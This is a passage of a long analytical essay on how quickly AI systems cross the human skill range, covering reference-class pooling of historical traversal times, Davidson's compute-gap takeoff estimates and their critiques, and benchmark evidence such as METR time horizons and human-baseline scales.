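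### Whether the cases could change places

Statisticians have a more precise version of Yudkowsky's barrel. A forecaster treats a set of cases as *exchangeable* if the probability she gives to a list of results doesn't depend on their order. Suppose she sees the five durations without the names of the tasks. If learning which duration belongs to chess and which to ImageNet would not change her prediction for the next task, the cases are exchangeable for her. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that, if the series could continue indefinitely, she can then reason as if each duration were an independent draw from one distribution that she does not fully know. Past cases help her because they show what that distribution looks like.

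Exchangeability depends on what the forecaster knows, so two people can reasonably disagree about it. Someone who knows only the five numbers has no reason to treat any of them differently. Someone who also knows that image classifiers entered the human range with a powerful new method, while Go programs spent decades without one, has a reason to separate those two cases.

The starting dates are another reason to hesitate before treating the old cases as interchangeable, even with each other. From the earliest start to the latest, the traversals took 38 years for draughts, 50 for chess, 30 for Go, 20 for StarCraft and 3 for ImageNet. Only the first two are out of descending order. If the durations were exchangeable, all 120 possible orders would be equally likely, and only five of them, about 4 percent, are at least this close to a steady decline. The evidence is weak, because the Go traversal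 may have taken as long as 49 years and it is easy to find a pattern in five numbers after seeing them. The decline may also come partly from the studies' 2020 cut-off, which excluded slow traversals that began late.

The claim that foundation models changed the reference class is about exchangeability. It means that if a forecaster learns that a foundation model, rather than a specialized system, will cover the human range on some task, she should change her estimate of how long that will take. The claim doesn't specify by how much. She can treat the specialized cases as exchangeable with one another, and the foundation-model cases likewise, and still think the two groups share something, such as the distance between a novice and a master. She can then learn something about foundation models from the specialized cases, though less than she could learn about another specialized system.

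### Pooling the two groups in part

Kahneman and Tversky illustrate the general principle with an editor who finds a manuscript more impressive than nineteen out of twenty similar books. The editor will probably predict sales in the top 5 percent. If first impressions had no relation to sales, the best prediction for every manuscript would be average sales. Impressions usually have some predictive value, so the best prediction lies between the average and the editor's prediction. The less reliable the impression is, the closer the best prediction is to the average.

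Partial pooling turns this principle into a calculation. It works best here on the logarithms of the durations, because traversal times differ by ratios. On a log scale, three years and six are as far apart as twenty-five and fifty. Let *n* be the number of specialized cases and *s*² the variance of their log durations. Let τ² be the variance between the averages of the two groups, so τ represents how far the forecaster thinks the foundation-model average could lie from the specialized one.

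Suppose one foundation model case comes in. The forecaster now has two estimates of the average for the new group. The specialized average could be wrong because it comes from only *n* cases, which contributes a variance of *s*²/*n*, and because the groups may differ, which adds τ². The new case could be wrong because single cases vary, which contributes *s*² if the new group is as varied as the old. If she weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, the weight on the new case is

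*w* = (τ² + *s*²/*n*) / (τ² + *s*²/*n* + *s*²)

and the specialized average gets the remaining 1 − *w*.

These numbers are only an illustration. The durations of 50, 30, 38, 20 and 3 years have a geometric mean (the average on the log scale, converted back to years) of about 20, and *s* is about 1.1. The new case is an invented one in which a foundation model took five years to cross the human range.

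| τ | Weight on the new case | Estimated typical traversal time | Range with a two-in-three chance of containing the next traversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 percent | 16 years | about 5 to 54 years |
| 1 | 50 percent | 10 years | about 3 to 40 years |
| 2 | 77 percent | 7 years | about 2 to 31 years |

A forecaster who sets τ at 0 believes that the kind of system makes no difference to how long a traversal takes. The new case becomes the sixth in a single pool, with a sixth of the weight. With τ at 1, before seeing the new case, she gives about a two-in-three chance that the typical time for foundation models is within a factor of 2.7 of that for specialized systems, or between roughly 7 and 55 years. With τ at 2, the factor is 7.4 and the range is about 3 to 150 years, so she learns little from the old cases. She would discard them altogether only if τ were infinite, and her estimate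 would then be five years, the duration of the single new case.

Depending on τ, the central estimate ranges from 7 to 16 years, but the three ranges mostly overlap. With one new case, people who disagree completely about foundation models should therefore still expect many of the same outcomes. More cases would also bring the central estimates closer together. If five new traversals had a geometric mean of five years, the estimates would be about 10, 6 and 5 years. This assumes that the five are independent, but several traversals by one model may not be.

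### What the calculation hides

Some of the durations are only minimums. Using the longest estimates for Go and draughts raises the geometric mean only from 20 years to about 24. The StarCraft figure is also too low. These errors affect the result less than choosing a different τ would.

Removing ImageNet changes the result much more. The geometric mean becomes about 33 years, and *s* falls from 1.1 to 0.4 because the four remaining cases, all games, took fairly similar times. The same new traversal of five years then gives an estimate of 22 years if τ is 0 and 6 if τ is 1. A five-year traversal would be very surprising based on the games alone, at almost five standard deviations below their average, but it is just over one standard deviation below the average when ImageNet is included. Four cases are too few to measure a spread well, but the answer still depends heavily on whether sorting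 photographs belongs in the same reference class as playing chess.

The endpoints also differ between cases. A five-year figure that stops when a model beats a group of experts covers less of the human range than a chess figure that covers all of it. Taking the logarithm does not correct for this, so the forecaster has to adjust the duration before she enters it or accept that she is comparing part of the range with the full range.

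Fast traversals by foundation models are subject to the same selection effect as the recent case studies. These models date from about the end of 2018, so as of 2026, any traversal that began and ended in their era took at most about eight years. If durations still followed the pattern of the five old cases, about one task in five would take less than eight years. A forecaster who looks through dozens of tasks should therefore expect to find some fast traversals even if nothing has changed. She can treat them as evidence of a change only if she also counts unfinished traversals.

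The calculation also treats slower and faster traversals as equally likely before the new case arrives. A forecaster with reason to expect one or the other should move the old average instead of only increasing τ. Suppose she believes that developers now add computing power twice as fast as they did for chess and Go, and that each tenfold increase covers as much of the human range as before. She should start from about 10 years instead of 20. With τ at 1, the new five-year traversal then lowers the estimate to about 7.

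She also cannestimate τ from the data, because two groups give only one difference between averages, and a single difference is not enough to measure how much such differences usually vary. In the illustration, it is uncertain whether the groups really differ at all, because a gap as large as the one between 20 years and 5 would occur about a quarter of the time if τ were 0. To estimate τ properly, a researcher would need traversal times from before and after many changes of method in AI, and no one has assembled such a record.

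The forecaster therefore has to choose τ from what she knows about why traversals take as long as they do. If they take long mainly because the distance from novice to master is large and each tenfold increase in computing power covers only a small part of it, τ should be small, since that could be as true of a language model as of a chess program. But a foundation model may get most of its skill at a task from training on other material, which none of the specialized systems could do. The more a model's progress depends on such training, the larger τ should be.

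## Takeoff models and the difference between one domain and many

A numerical model of takeoff also needs an assumption about how far evidence from one task carries over to others. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, splits the problem into a distance and a speed. He calls the distance the effective FLOP gap. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and *effective compute* is the number of FLOPs in a training run, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. One operation with 2025 algorithms might count as ten with 2020 algorithms.

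The gap is the effective compute needed to train AI that can perform all cognitive tasks, divided by the amount needed for AI that can perform 20 percent of them. Davidson weights the tasks by economic value, as in his definition of takeoff. His best guess for the gap is 10,000, but he considers anything from 10 to 100,000,000 plausible.

The speed is how fast effective compute in the largest training run grows through better software, cheaper computation and higher spending. Davidson estimates that effective compute would roughly triple each year if nobody used AI to speed up AI research, so crossing a 10,000-fold gap would take about eight years. In his full simulation, where AI gradually takes over research, the crossing takes five years with his best-guess inputs. When he varies the inputs across their plausible ranges, the median is three years.

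The eight-year version is the easiest to reason with because every factor of ten in the gap adds two years. A tenfold gap takes two years to cross and a 100-million-fold gap takes sixteen. But Davidson's growth rate may be out of date. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay from an AI safety organisation, puts recent growth at about fifteenfold a year. At that rate, AI would cross a 10,000-fold gap in under three and a half years, even without doing any of the research itself. The two estimates may not count the same improvements, but they differ enough that the growth rate matters as much as the size of the gap.

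### Evidence from a single domain

Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* estimates the gap partly from the kind of evidence Grace used, how far a program has to improve to cross the human range on one task. He measures this in computation instead of years. The best Go player is about 2,800 Elo points above an intermediate amateur, and each doubling of training computation gave AlphaGo between 300 and 700 points. Covering that distance would therefore take four to nine doublings, or 16 to 500 times as much computation.

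Since the gap concerns economic value, Davidson also tries starting at the level where someone might pay a Go player. That level, slightly below professional strength, is about 1,400 points below the top, and 3 to 30 times as much computation would cover the difference.

His other example gives a much larger number. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much effective compute as GPT-2. Davidson guesses that a model able to do 20 percent of language tasks would need two more improvements of that size to do all of them, or roughly 100,000 times as much effective compute. He lowers this to 10,000 because researchers have since found more efficient ways to scale up training. He bases the guess on his impression of how much better GPT-3 was than GPT-2, which he calls extremely rough.

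The Go and GPT estimates differ by a factor of about a thousand, mainly because they measure different things. Go is one game, whereas language tasks include much of what people do in offices. Davidson lists the GPT comparison under a single domain, but it is evidence about many tasks. He acknowledges that both figures are too low for the whole economy, and that Go's is much further off.

### The reviewer's objection

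One of Davidson's reviewers doubts that evidence from within a domain belongs in the estimate of the gap at all. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* describes the gap as running from the economically useful task that is easiest for AI, compared with people, to the one that is hardest. The reviewer points out that AI had already crossed the whole human range in many domains but had not entered it in others. A forecaster who knows how much computation it takes to cross the range in Go still doesn't know how much more AI needs before it can start on the harder work.

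Evidence from Go can make the gap look too large. Only the very best players earn a living from the game, so most of the distance from novice to champion has no direct economic value, and much of it comes from differences in motivation and experience. The evidence can also make the gap look too small, because it doesn't reflect how much domains differ in difficulty for AI.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI needs 100 times as much effective compute to cross the paid part of the human range in any domain, and enters the hardest domain with 10,000 times as much as it needed to enter the easiest. From the first entry to the last exit, effective compute has to grow a millionfold. Even a perfect measurement of Go would reveal only the factor of 100, so treating it as the growth needed across all domains would be an underestimate by a factor of 10,000. In the earlier example of ten skills,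 the factor of 100 corresponds to *t* and the factor of 10,000 to *g*, the spacing between skills.

The objection applies equally to Grace's step from single games to general competence, but it does not weaken her evidence about how long AI takes to cross the human range. A forecaster needs to compare tasks with one another to estimate how long AI will take to go from doing a fifth of all work to doing all of it.

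### Heights on Moravec's landscape

To make that comparison, the reviewer adapts roboticist Hans Moravec's picture of AI's abilities as water rising over a landscape of tasks such as arithmetic, chess, driving, science and art. The water covers the low ground first and eventually the peaks. In the reviewer's version, the area of each place is the size of the market for that work. Its height is how hard the work is for AI relative to people who can compete in that market, measured in factors of ten of training compute.

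The public version of Davidson's report explains the gap with Moravec's picture of water rising over a landscape. The reviewer defines the gap as the height of the highest peak above the lowest point. Davidson starts measuring when the water has covered 20 percent of the land, so he would get a smaller number from the same landscape.

Nobody has surveyed how much training computation different kinds of work require, but Davidson offers two rough measurements. One compares AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, with GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT language model. Both had somewhat over 100 million parameters, but AlphaStar took about 20,000 times as much computation to train, partly because a player has to act for a long time before learning whether a strategy worked. If some valuable work needs training like AlphaStar's and other work needs only training like GPT-1's, the gap is probably more than 10,000-fold.

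The reviewer adds that such differences could multiply. If the easiest and hardest language tasks are a factor of 10,000 apart, and tasks that AI learns by trial and error take another 10,000 times as much compute, the extremes are a factor of 100 million apart. This matters only if the tasks at both extremes have economic value. The estimate also assumes that AI would learn the trial-and-error tasks from scratch, as AlphaStar mostly had to. Developers can now start with a model that has already learned from text and then add trial and error, which may take much less compute.

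Davidson's other measurement comes from a 2020 forecast by Lukas Finnveden. OpenAI had tested eight models of different sizes, the largest of them GPT-3, on the same benchmarks, and Finnveden extended the trends to larger models. With straight lines, the last benchmark to pass 90 percent would need about 10,000 times as much computation as the first. With S-shaped curves, which flatten near the top, the factor was about 100,000.

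These factors leave out the benchmark on which the models did worst, a set of questions people wrote to fool language models. They also include a word-prediction test that closely resembles GPT-3's training. Davidson removes that test and allows for more efficient training, which lowers his estimate to about 1,000. He then multiplies it by 100, which is a guess, to get 100,000. He does this because researchers choose benchmarks that are neither trivial nor hopeless for current models, while paid work varies much more in difficulty.

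Finnveden's forecast is the most relevant evidence here about foundation models, because a single model attempts all the tasks. If he was right, that model would not cross the human range on every task at once. A 10,000-fold spread would put the first and last benchmarks about eight years apart at Davidson's speed, or three and a half years apart at Redwood's.

Finnveden also thought a model would more likely than not reach near-perfect scores on these benchmarks with 100,000 to a million times GPT-3's training computation, before allowing for better algorithms. If effective compute has grown fifteenfold a year since GPT-3 appeared in mid-2020, it passed those two levels in late 2024 and mid-2025. By then, leading models were scoring above experts on GPQA, which is harder than most of the tests in Finnveden's set. His forecast therefore looks about right or a little slow, although GPQA was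 not in the set and Redwood's growth rate may not hold for the earlier years.

Finnveden's predicted spread between benchmarks is harder to check. He later added Google's PaLM and PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4 to his graphs, but he had GPT-4's scores on only a few benchmarks. OpenAI also did not disclose how much computation it used to train GPT-4, so anyone placing it on the graph has to guess that amount.

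### What a larger brain or a larger model gains

Davidson also uses the relation between brain size and intelligence. From a few studies, he concludes that a 10 percent larger brain might add about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase in size equals about twenty-four successive 10 percent increases, which would add about 110 points. Davidson judges that such a gain, from an IQ of 45 to 155, would take someone from being able to do less than a fifth of economic tasks to nearly all of them.

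How much training computation this implies depends on whether a larger brain also needs more experience. In AI, training a model ten times as large most efficiently takes ten times as much data, and so a hundred times as much computation. But people with larger brains do not have ten times as much experience. If only size counts, the gap in computation is tenfold. The reviewer favours this reading because there is some evidence that species with larger brains take longer to learn, but none that individuals with larger brains do.

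Comparing people with chimpanzees gives a similar result. Human brains are about three times as large, and Davidson allows another factor of three for better "software", which suggests a gap of 10 to 100.

All these comparisons put ability on a single scale, but a machine's ability can vary widely between tasks. Davidson notes that a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 cannot do mentally. AI with large advantages at some tasks could automate a fifth of the economy while remaining far behind people at the rest, which would make the gap wider than the brain comparison suggests. He therefore raises his brain-based estimate to between 100 and 1,000.

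Grace instead used brains to argue that general AI might cross the human range faster than chess programs did. Doubling the hardware gives a chess program 30 to 60 Elo points, but she roughly estimated that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300. At 300 points per doubling, a player would get from a beginner's 800 Elo to the human record in seven doublings, compared with 35 to 70 doublings at the chess programs' rate.

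The figure for brains is the weak part of this comparison. The largest healthy adult brains are roughly twice the size of the smallest, so even one doubling extends a modest correlation to the edge of what researchers have observed, and seven doublings go far beyond it. The correlation may also have other causes, such as childhood health. For the figure to hold, a larger brain would also have to improve chess skill in particular, which depends heavily on practice.

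Doubling a chess program's hardware speed lets it search more positions before each move, while doubling the size of a brain might also let it learn more from every game. AlphaGo's 300 to 700 Elo points came from doubling the computation used for learning, and they match or exceed Grace's figure for brains. Elo points in Go and chess are not strictly equivalent, but the comparison suggests that her contrast is mostly between search and learning. Foundation models learn, so her argument that general AI could cross the human range faster applies to them better than the chess record does.

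Redwood Research estimates the gain for language models directly by comparing their scores with the spread of human scores. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 1.2 standard deviations on the American law-school admission test, by 1.0 and 1.4 on the quantitative and verbal parts of the Graduate Record Examination, and by 0.5 on the SAT, a college admission test. Redwood guesses that GPT-4 used 10 to 30 times as much effective compute, which would make the gain about one standard deviation for each tenfold increase.

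Results from OpenAI's later reasoning models suggest the same rate. Each step from o1-preview to o1 to o3 improved scores by about one standard deviation on Codeforces and on AIME, a mathematics contest, and OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much computation as o1. Redwood's final estimate is about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, with what it calls "huge error bars". Gains also differ greatly between tests. By the same conversion, GPT-4's rise from the 10th to the 90th percentile on the bar exam is about 2.6 standard deviations, while its gain on the writing part of the Graduate Record Examination is zero.

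Redwood's estimates from brain sizes (2 to 6 standard deviations per tenfold increase) and from AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero (2 to 4), both suggest faster gains. If language models gain only 1 to 1.2, the 110 IQ points in Davidson's calculation, about 7.3 standard deviations, would take six or seven tenfold increases to cover instead of one or two. Exam scores are not IQ scores, but at that rate Davidson's estimate of the gap would go from the smallest to one of the largest.

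Redwood's rate also gives a rough estimate of how long AI would take to go from the median to the best person in a single profession. In a field of two million people, the best person is about five standard deviations above the median. AI would need four or five tenfold increases to cover that distance, which would take about four years at fifteenfold a year. Chess programs, at their average pace of 37.6 points a year, needed about thirty-seven years to get from an average player's rating to the human record.

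Four years is probably too short. That estimate assumes that gains on exams carry over to a whole profession. Redwood itself also expects its rule to overestimate the speed of progress near the top of the human range, because AI has historically taken a long time to cross that range. The older cases are therefore still useful for correcting an estimate built on language models.

Under Redwood's alternative rule, each tenfold increase improves a system's rank among professionals by a factor of twenty. The two rules give similar results over most of the range but differ at the top. Moving from about 63rd in the field to first takes 0.8 tenfold increases under the rule that each one adds 1.2 standard deviations, and 1.4 under the rank rule.

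### Combining the estimates

Davidson gives each kind of evidence a weight from one to five. Five of them come with a number.

| Evidence | Davidson's estimate of the gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between domains | 100,000 | 4 |
| Progress within one domain | 100,000 | 3 |
| Human brain size | 100 to 1,000 | 3 |
| Animal brain size | 1,000 | 2 |
| Horizon length | more than 100,000 | 2 |

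Horizon length is how long a model must act before its results show whether a change to it was an improvement. A model might learn to answer customers from exchanges lasting seconds but need months of feedback to learn to run a project, and that difference alone could multiply the computation needed for learning by 100,000. Davidson gives horizon length a low weight because he is unsure the concept is useful.

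Averaging the five on a log scale, with 100,000 for horizon length, gives about 15,000, close to his overall guess of 10,000. The reviewer objects to averaging because several of these numbers are lower bounds. If one survey shows that a hill is at least 100 metres high and another shows that it is at least 500, the hill is at least 500 metres high, and an average of 300 would contradict the second survey.

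The reviewer accepts IQ as one such bound, since even people who could never earn money at Go can earn it at something, and more demanding work tends to require a higher IQ. But tasks also differ in how hard they are for machines relative to people. AI has to advance along both dimensions, which should take longer than the first alone. Evidence from brains can therefore raise the estimate of the gap but should not lower it.

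By the reviewer's rule, the gap is at least 100,000, which takes ten years to cross at Davidson's original speed, instead of eight. Davidson's report partly addresses this criticism. It describes the evidence from brains and single domains as low-end estimates, and he raised the brain figures before averaging them. But he does not show that he raised them enough, and the reviewer is right that a true lower bound should not reduce the result.

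Taking the largest bound is also risky when every bound is a guess, because the largest may be the one with the biggest error. The bound of 100,000 for differences between domains includes Davidson's guessed factor of 100 for the variety of real work, and the benchmarks support only 1,000 without it.

Even if tasks differ greatly in difficulty, the gap could be much smaller if employers can't hand over part of a job until AI can do most of it. Davidson imagines 100 basic tasks, with every job using 90 of them, and supposes that an employer can hand over part of a job only when AI can do 80 of its 90 tasks. If AI masters the tasks one at a time in random order, almost nothing changes in any job until it has mastered about 89 of the 100. All the jobs then become fully automatable over the last eleven. Crossings spread over many years could therefore still produce a short takeoff in the economy.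 The effect depends on how hard it is to hand over part of a job, and it would be weaker if firms reorganised their work around what AI can already do.

If a model like Davidson's applies, the reviewer thinks a wider gap could make takeoff slower than the model predicts. But the reviewer also sees a good chance that takeoff will be much faster, because of new techniques like chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Such a technique can suddenly change what a trained model can do, while Davidson's model represents every advance in algorithms as a gradual increase in effective compute.

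## How fast and how unevenly language models have crossed the human range

Language models passed the experts on GPQA within about a year, but they were already well inside the human range when the test appeared. Measures that link many tests cover more of the range. On technical questions, they suggest that models took about two and a half years to get from the average person's level to an expert's and may take five to reach the top of the human range. Models lag by years at other skills.

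### One science test

*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, a March 2026 study by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, lists three human scores for GPQA Diamond. People who had or were pursuing doctorates in fields other than the question's scored 21.9 percent, while those in the question's field scored 81.2 percent. A separate group of PhD-level experts recruited by OpenAI scored 69.7 percent.

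Each question has four possible answers, so the non-experts did worse than random guessing. This can happen because the test mainly includes questions that most non-experts had got wrong and the experts had got right. That selection also raises the first experts' score, and it may explain why OpenAI's recruits, who saw the questions only after they had been selected, scored more than eleven points lower.

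OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.7 percent in December 2024, which Margondai and colleagues describe as a gain of 48.9 points in one year, so the best model a year earlier scored about 38.8 percent. That model was already ahead of the non-experts, so the test results don't show when models passed them. Both expert scores lie between 38.8 and 87.7, so models passed both groups of experts within the same year. If the best score had risen steadily, it would have passed OpenAI's recruits after about eight months and the original experts after about ten.

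### Human groups on the models' scale

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to cover more of the range with a method from Google DeepMind and the research institute Epoch AI. The method puts models and tests on one scale, even if the models have not all taken the same tests. The lab added groups of people to the data as if they were models.

| Human group | Position on the scale | When the best models passed it |
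|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | not yet, as of March 2026 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027, by forecast |

In this study, average humans are mostly crowd workers, skilled generalists are well-educated people outside their own field, and top performers are the few people who scored clearly above typical experts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is level with domain experts. GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, is at 2.81.

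Between late 2022 and 2025, the best models gained roughly 0.8 units a year. Top performers are two units above domain experts, about as far as domain experts are above average humans. The Policy Lab extended a straight line through the best models to get its forecast of October 2027, with a 95 percent interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

This interval looks too narrow, because the position of top performers depends on two scores. These are the top player's 90 percent on GeoBench, a geography test, and a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist's 90 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems. The medallist attempted problems of every level, but the scale uses the result as a score on the hardest level. A score on that level alone would probably have been lower, which would put top performers lower on the scale and make the crossing earlier. Moving top performers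 by half a unit changes the date by about seven months, enough to take it outside the interval.

Most of the other groups have only two to four scores each. The Policy Lab also removed 8 of its 38 tests before calculating these results. The removed tests, many of which concern common sense, are easy for people but have historically been hard for models. When the lab included all 38, average humans ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts.

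This absurd result arose because the average humans had mostly taken common-sense tests, on which they scored very well, while the experts had mostly taken hard science tests. The method rates a test's difficulty by how poorly models score on it, so the average humans got a lot of credit for ordinary common sense. After the researchers filled in some of the missing scores with estimates, most expert groups moved back above the average humans, who still ranked too high.

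Removing the eight tests is a reasonable way to rank people by technical skill, but it also removes tasks on which AI was behind. The remaining dates therefore cannot show how much the timing of crossing the human range varies between kinds of task. A commenter objected that average people and experts still have jobs, so models clearly have not surpassed them in general. The researchers replied that their claim covers only accuracy on well-defined test questions.

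A revised version from the end of August 2026 replaces the single scale with four, one for each kind of skill. On scientific knowledge, models had passed every human group. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed average people but not domain experts, whom they would reach in spring 2027 if the trend continued. On long tasks that require acting on a computer, they were only just reaching the level of skilled generalists. The fourth scale, for older question-answering tests, was uninformative because nobody had run those tests on recent models.

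The revision assumes that experts are at least as good as average people at every skill, because the scores were too sparse to settle the order, so it does not test whether experts are better. It also moves the olympiad medallist from top performers to domain experts. Four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently, which shifted some forecast dates by years. The finding that models are further along in science than in long computer tasks is more credible than any single forecast date.

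### Longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of tasks instead of the skill level of the people who do them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's *50 percent time horizon* as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes people two hours.

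METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of a task by how long it takes paid professionals, who have about five years of experience on average. METR runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to task length. The model's horizon is the task length at which this curve passes 50 percent. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check whether the solution is right.

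From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. METR (2026) recalculated the trend in January with a larger set of tasks, keeping the old values for the earliest models, and found the same doubling time of 196 days. From 2024 onwards, the horizon may have doubled faster, about every four months.

In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above sixteen hours were unreliable with its tasks. It published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, or roughly forty hours, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. This account is second-hand, but it fits the earlier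 figures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes. Going from 59 minutes to forty hours takes a little over five doublings, and Astra came out about nineteen months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gives a doubling time of about three and a half months.

Estimates for individual models are less certain than a smooth curve suggests. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, but METR had only fourteen tasks of that length. Solving one more of those tasks raises a model's success rate on them by seven percentage points. The longer trend is more reliable because it draws on many models and on tasks that take from seconds to hours.

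A time horizon measures how long a project a model can complete, using competent professionals who are new to the project as the point of comparison. A model that can do a week of such work can do more of a professional's job than one limited to shorter projects, but it may do the work no better than a new employee would. Time horizons therefore can't be used to place a model within the human range or to measure how long AI takes to get from the level of an ordinary programmer to that of the best one.

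### Different kinds of task

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates time horizons for nine existing tests, mostly from published scores. Where only an overall score was available, METR had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, so some of the estimates could be far off.

| Kind of task | Horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, competition mathematics and software | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
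| Operating a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Driving, with Tesla's software | measured from the distance between driver interventions | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | over 50 percent success on videos an hour long | no meaningful horizon |

The computer-use tests give an estimate of *g*, the spacing between skills in the earlier example. The computer-use horizon was fifty times shorter than the software horizon, which put it between five and six doublings behind. At four months per doubling, that is almost two years, which matches METR's estimate of the delay. Both horizons were growing at similar rates, so the delay was roughly constant.

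Driving was falling further behind, since a horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in two years, while one that doubles every twenty months grows a little more than twofold. But Tesla's software is specialized, so its slow progress may reflect either the difficulty of driving or how engineers built the software. The data also come from drivers who choose when to use it, and METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla.

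Length is not always a good measure of difficulty. Models answered questions about long videos almost as well as questions about short ones, probably because a question about an hour of video does not require many more steps than one about two minutes. METR therefore left the video tests out of its main comparison. It also had almost no data on skills with short horizons, which may be the last to cross the human range, and none on most of what nurses and managers do.

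### Research work inside a company

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how well the company's coding agents, models that program on their own, do on tasks from its own research. Between March and October, they improved from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that would take four to eight.

Fitting a curve like METR's to these four numbers gives a 50 percent horizon of about forty-five minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. This rough calculation implies a doubling time of four to five months, close to the pace on METR's tests. Both horizons are much shorter than the work week reported for Astra.

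The gap comes partly from how METR and OpenAI measure human time. METR times people who are new to the task and says that someone familiar with the project would often be quicker. If OpenAI estimates how long its own researchers would take, two hours on its scale could be much longer on METR's. The rest of the gap probably comes from the work itself. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite test of success, and in its earlier studies, models did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the whole result.

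Technology writer Ramez Naam draws a stronger conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons than the tests suggest, and that the gap is widening. He compares growth rates using the task length at which agents succeed 80 percent of the time. In OpenAI's figures, success fell less steeply by October as tasks got longer, so agents had improved most on harder tasks while remaining unreliable on easier ones. That could make the 80 percent horizon grow more slowly than the 50 percent horizon. Naam's standard is more useful for an employer who needs reliable work.

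Success also varies with the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent of those that involved launching them and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. METR's November tests included work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

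Even tasks of similar length and type can produce very different results. GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of about two hours and seventeen minutes. METR found that on tasks that took people between ninety minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Its 50 percent success rate came partly from averaging these two groups.

### An uneven profile

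*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores models on ten broad abilities, adapting the way psychologists divide and test human intelligence. Each ability is worth up to ten points, and the full score of 100 represents the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57.

Mathematics rose from 4 points to 10, reading and writing from 6 to 10, and reasoning about new problems from 0 to 7. Hearing went from 0 to 6, vision from 0 to 4, working memory from 2 to 4 and general knowledge from 8 to 9. The other three abilities did not improve, with both models scoring 4 for retrieving what they had learned, 3 for speed and 0 for storing new long-term memories.

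Exam scores followed the same pattern between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with many rising together and a few not changing. A straight line through the two totals would reach 100 in early 2029, but reaching 100 by then would require faster progress in memory, where the score had stayed at zero.

The total depends on how one combines the ability scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, questions whether a system that cannot retain new information deserves credit for general intelligence because it is fast. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an ordinary average, so high scores can offset low ones. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, would give both models zero. The ten separate scores are more informative than either total.

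A score of 100 would also leave AI well short of the top of the human range, because it represents a well-educated adult, not the best mathematician or writer. As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues had listed scores on the project's website only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Later models are still uneven, though they were measured differently. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* uses an index that Epoch AI calculates from many tests. Astra scored a record 170 on the index's mathematics tests but 164 on software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The two companies' best models therefore have different strengths, and a date for when "AI" passed people may refer to a different model on each test.

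### The people in the comparison

A crossing date is only as reliable as the human score it depends on. The Policy Lab cites a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, which found that human baselines in AI evaluations were generally neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support firm comparisons between people and models. The Policy Lab's own list shows the problem, since its human scores come from sources ranging from thousands of crowd workers to a single student, and the participants had different time limits, rewards and tools.

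METR also had to improvise for its cross-domain study. The researcher Thomas Kwa estimated the difficulty of MATH problems by timing himself, and he got 24 of 28 right. For LiveCodeBench, a programming test, he relied on his memory of how long similar problems took him when he was preparing for job interviews. METR disclosed all this and found similar trends across several tests, so the errors may not change the overall picture much, though they could easily shift a single horizon estimate.

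Some comparisons use human scores that nobody measured. For office tasks and household chores, Margondai and colleagues assume a human score of 100 percent because people routinely do these tasks. In their comparison of medical diagnoses, the doctors were generalists who could not search for information, and the model's result came from a preprint by its vendor.

*Average human* also means different things on different tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, crowd workers scored 34.5 percent, where guessing would give 25. Most of them had not studied the subjects, so they were close to beginners. On SimpleBench, a common-sense test, nine people without special training scored 83.7 percent. They had practised common sense all their lives, so they were probably close to the top of the human range. A model that passes the average human has therefore covered very little of the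 human range on MMLU but most of it on SimpleBench.

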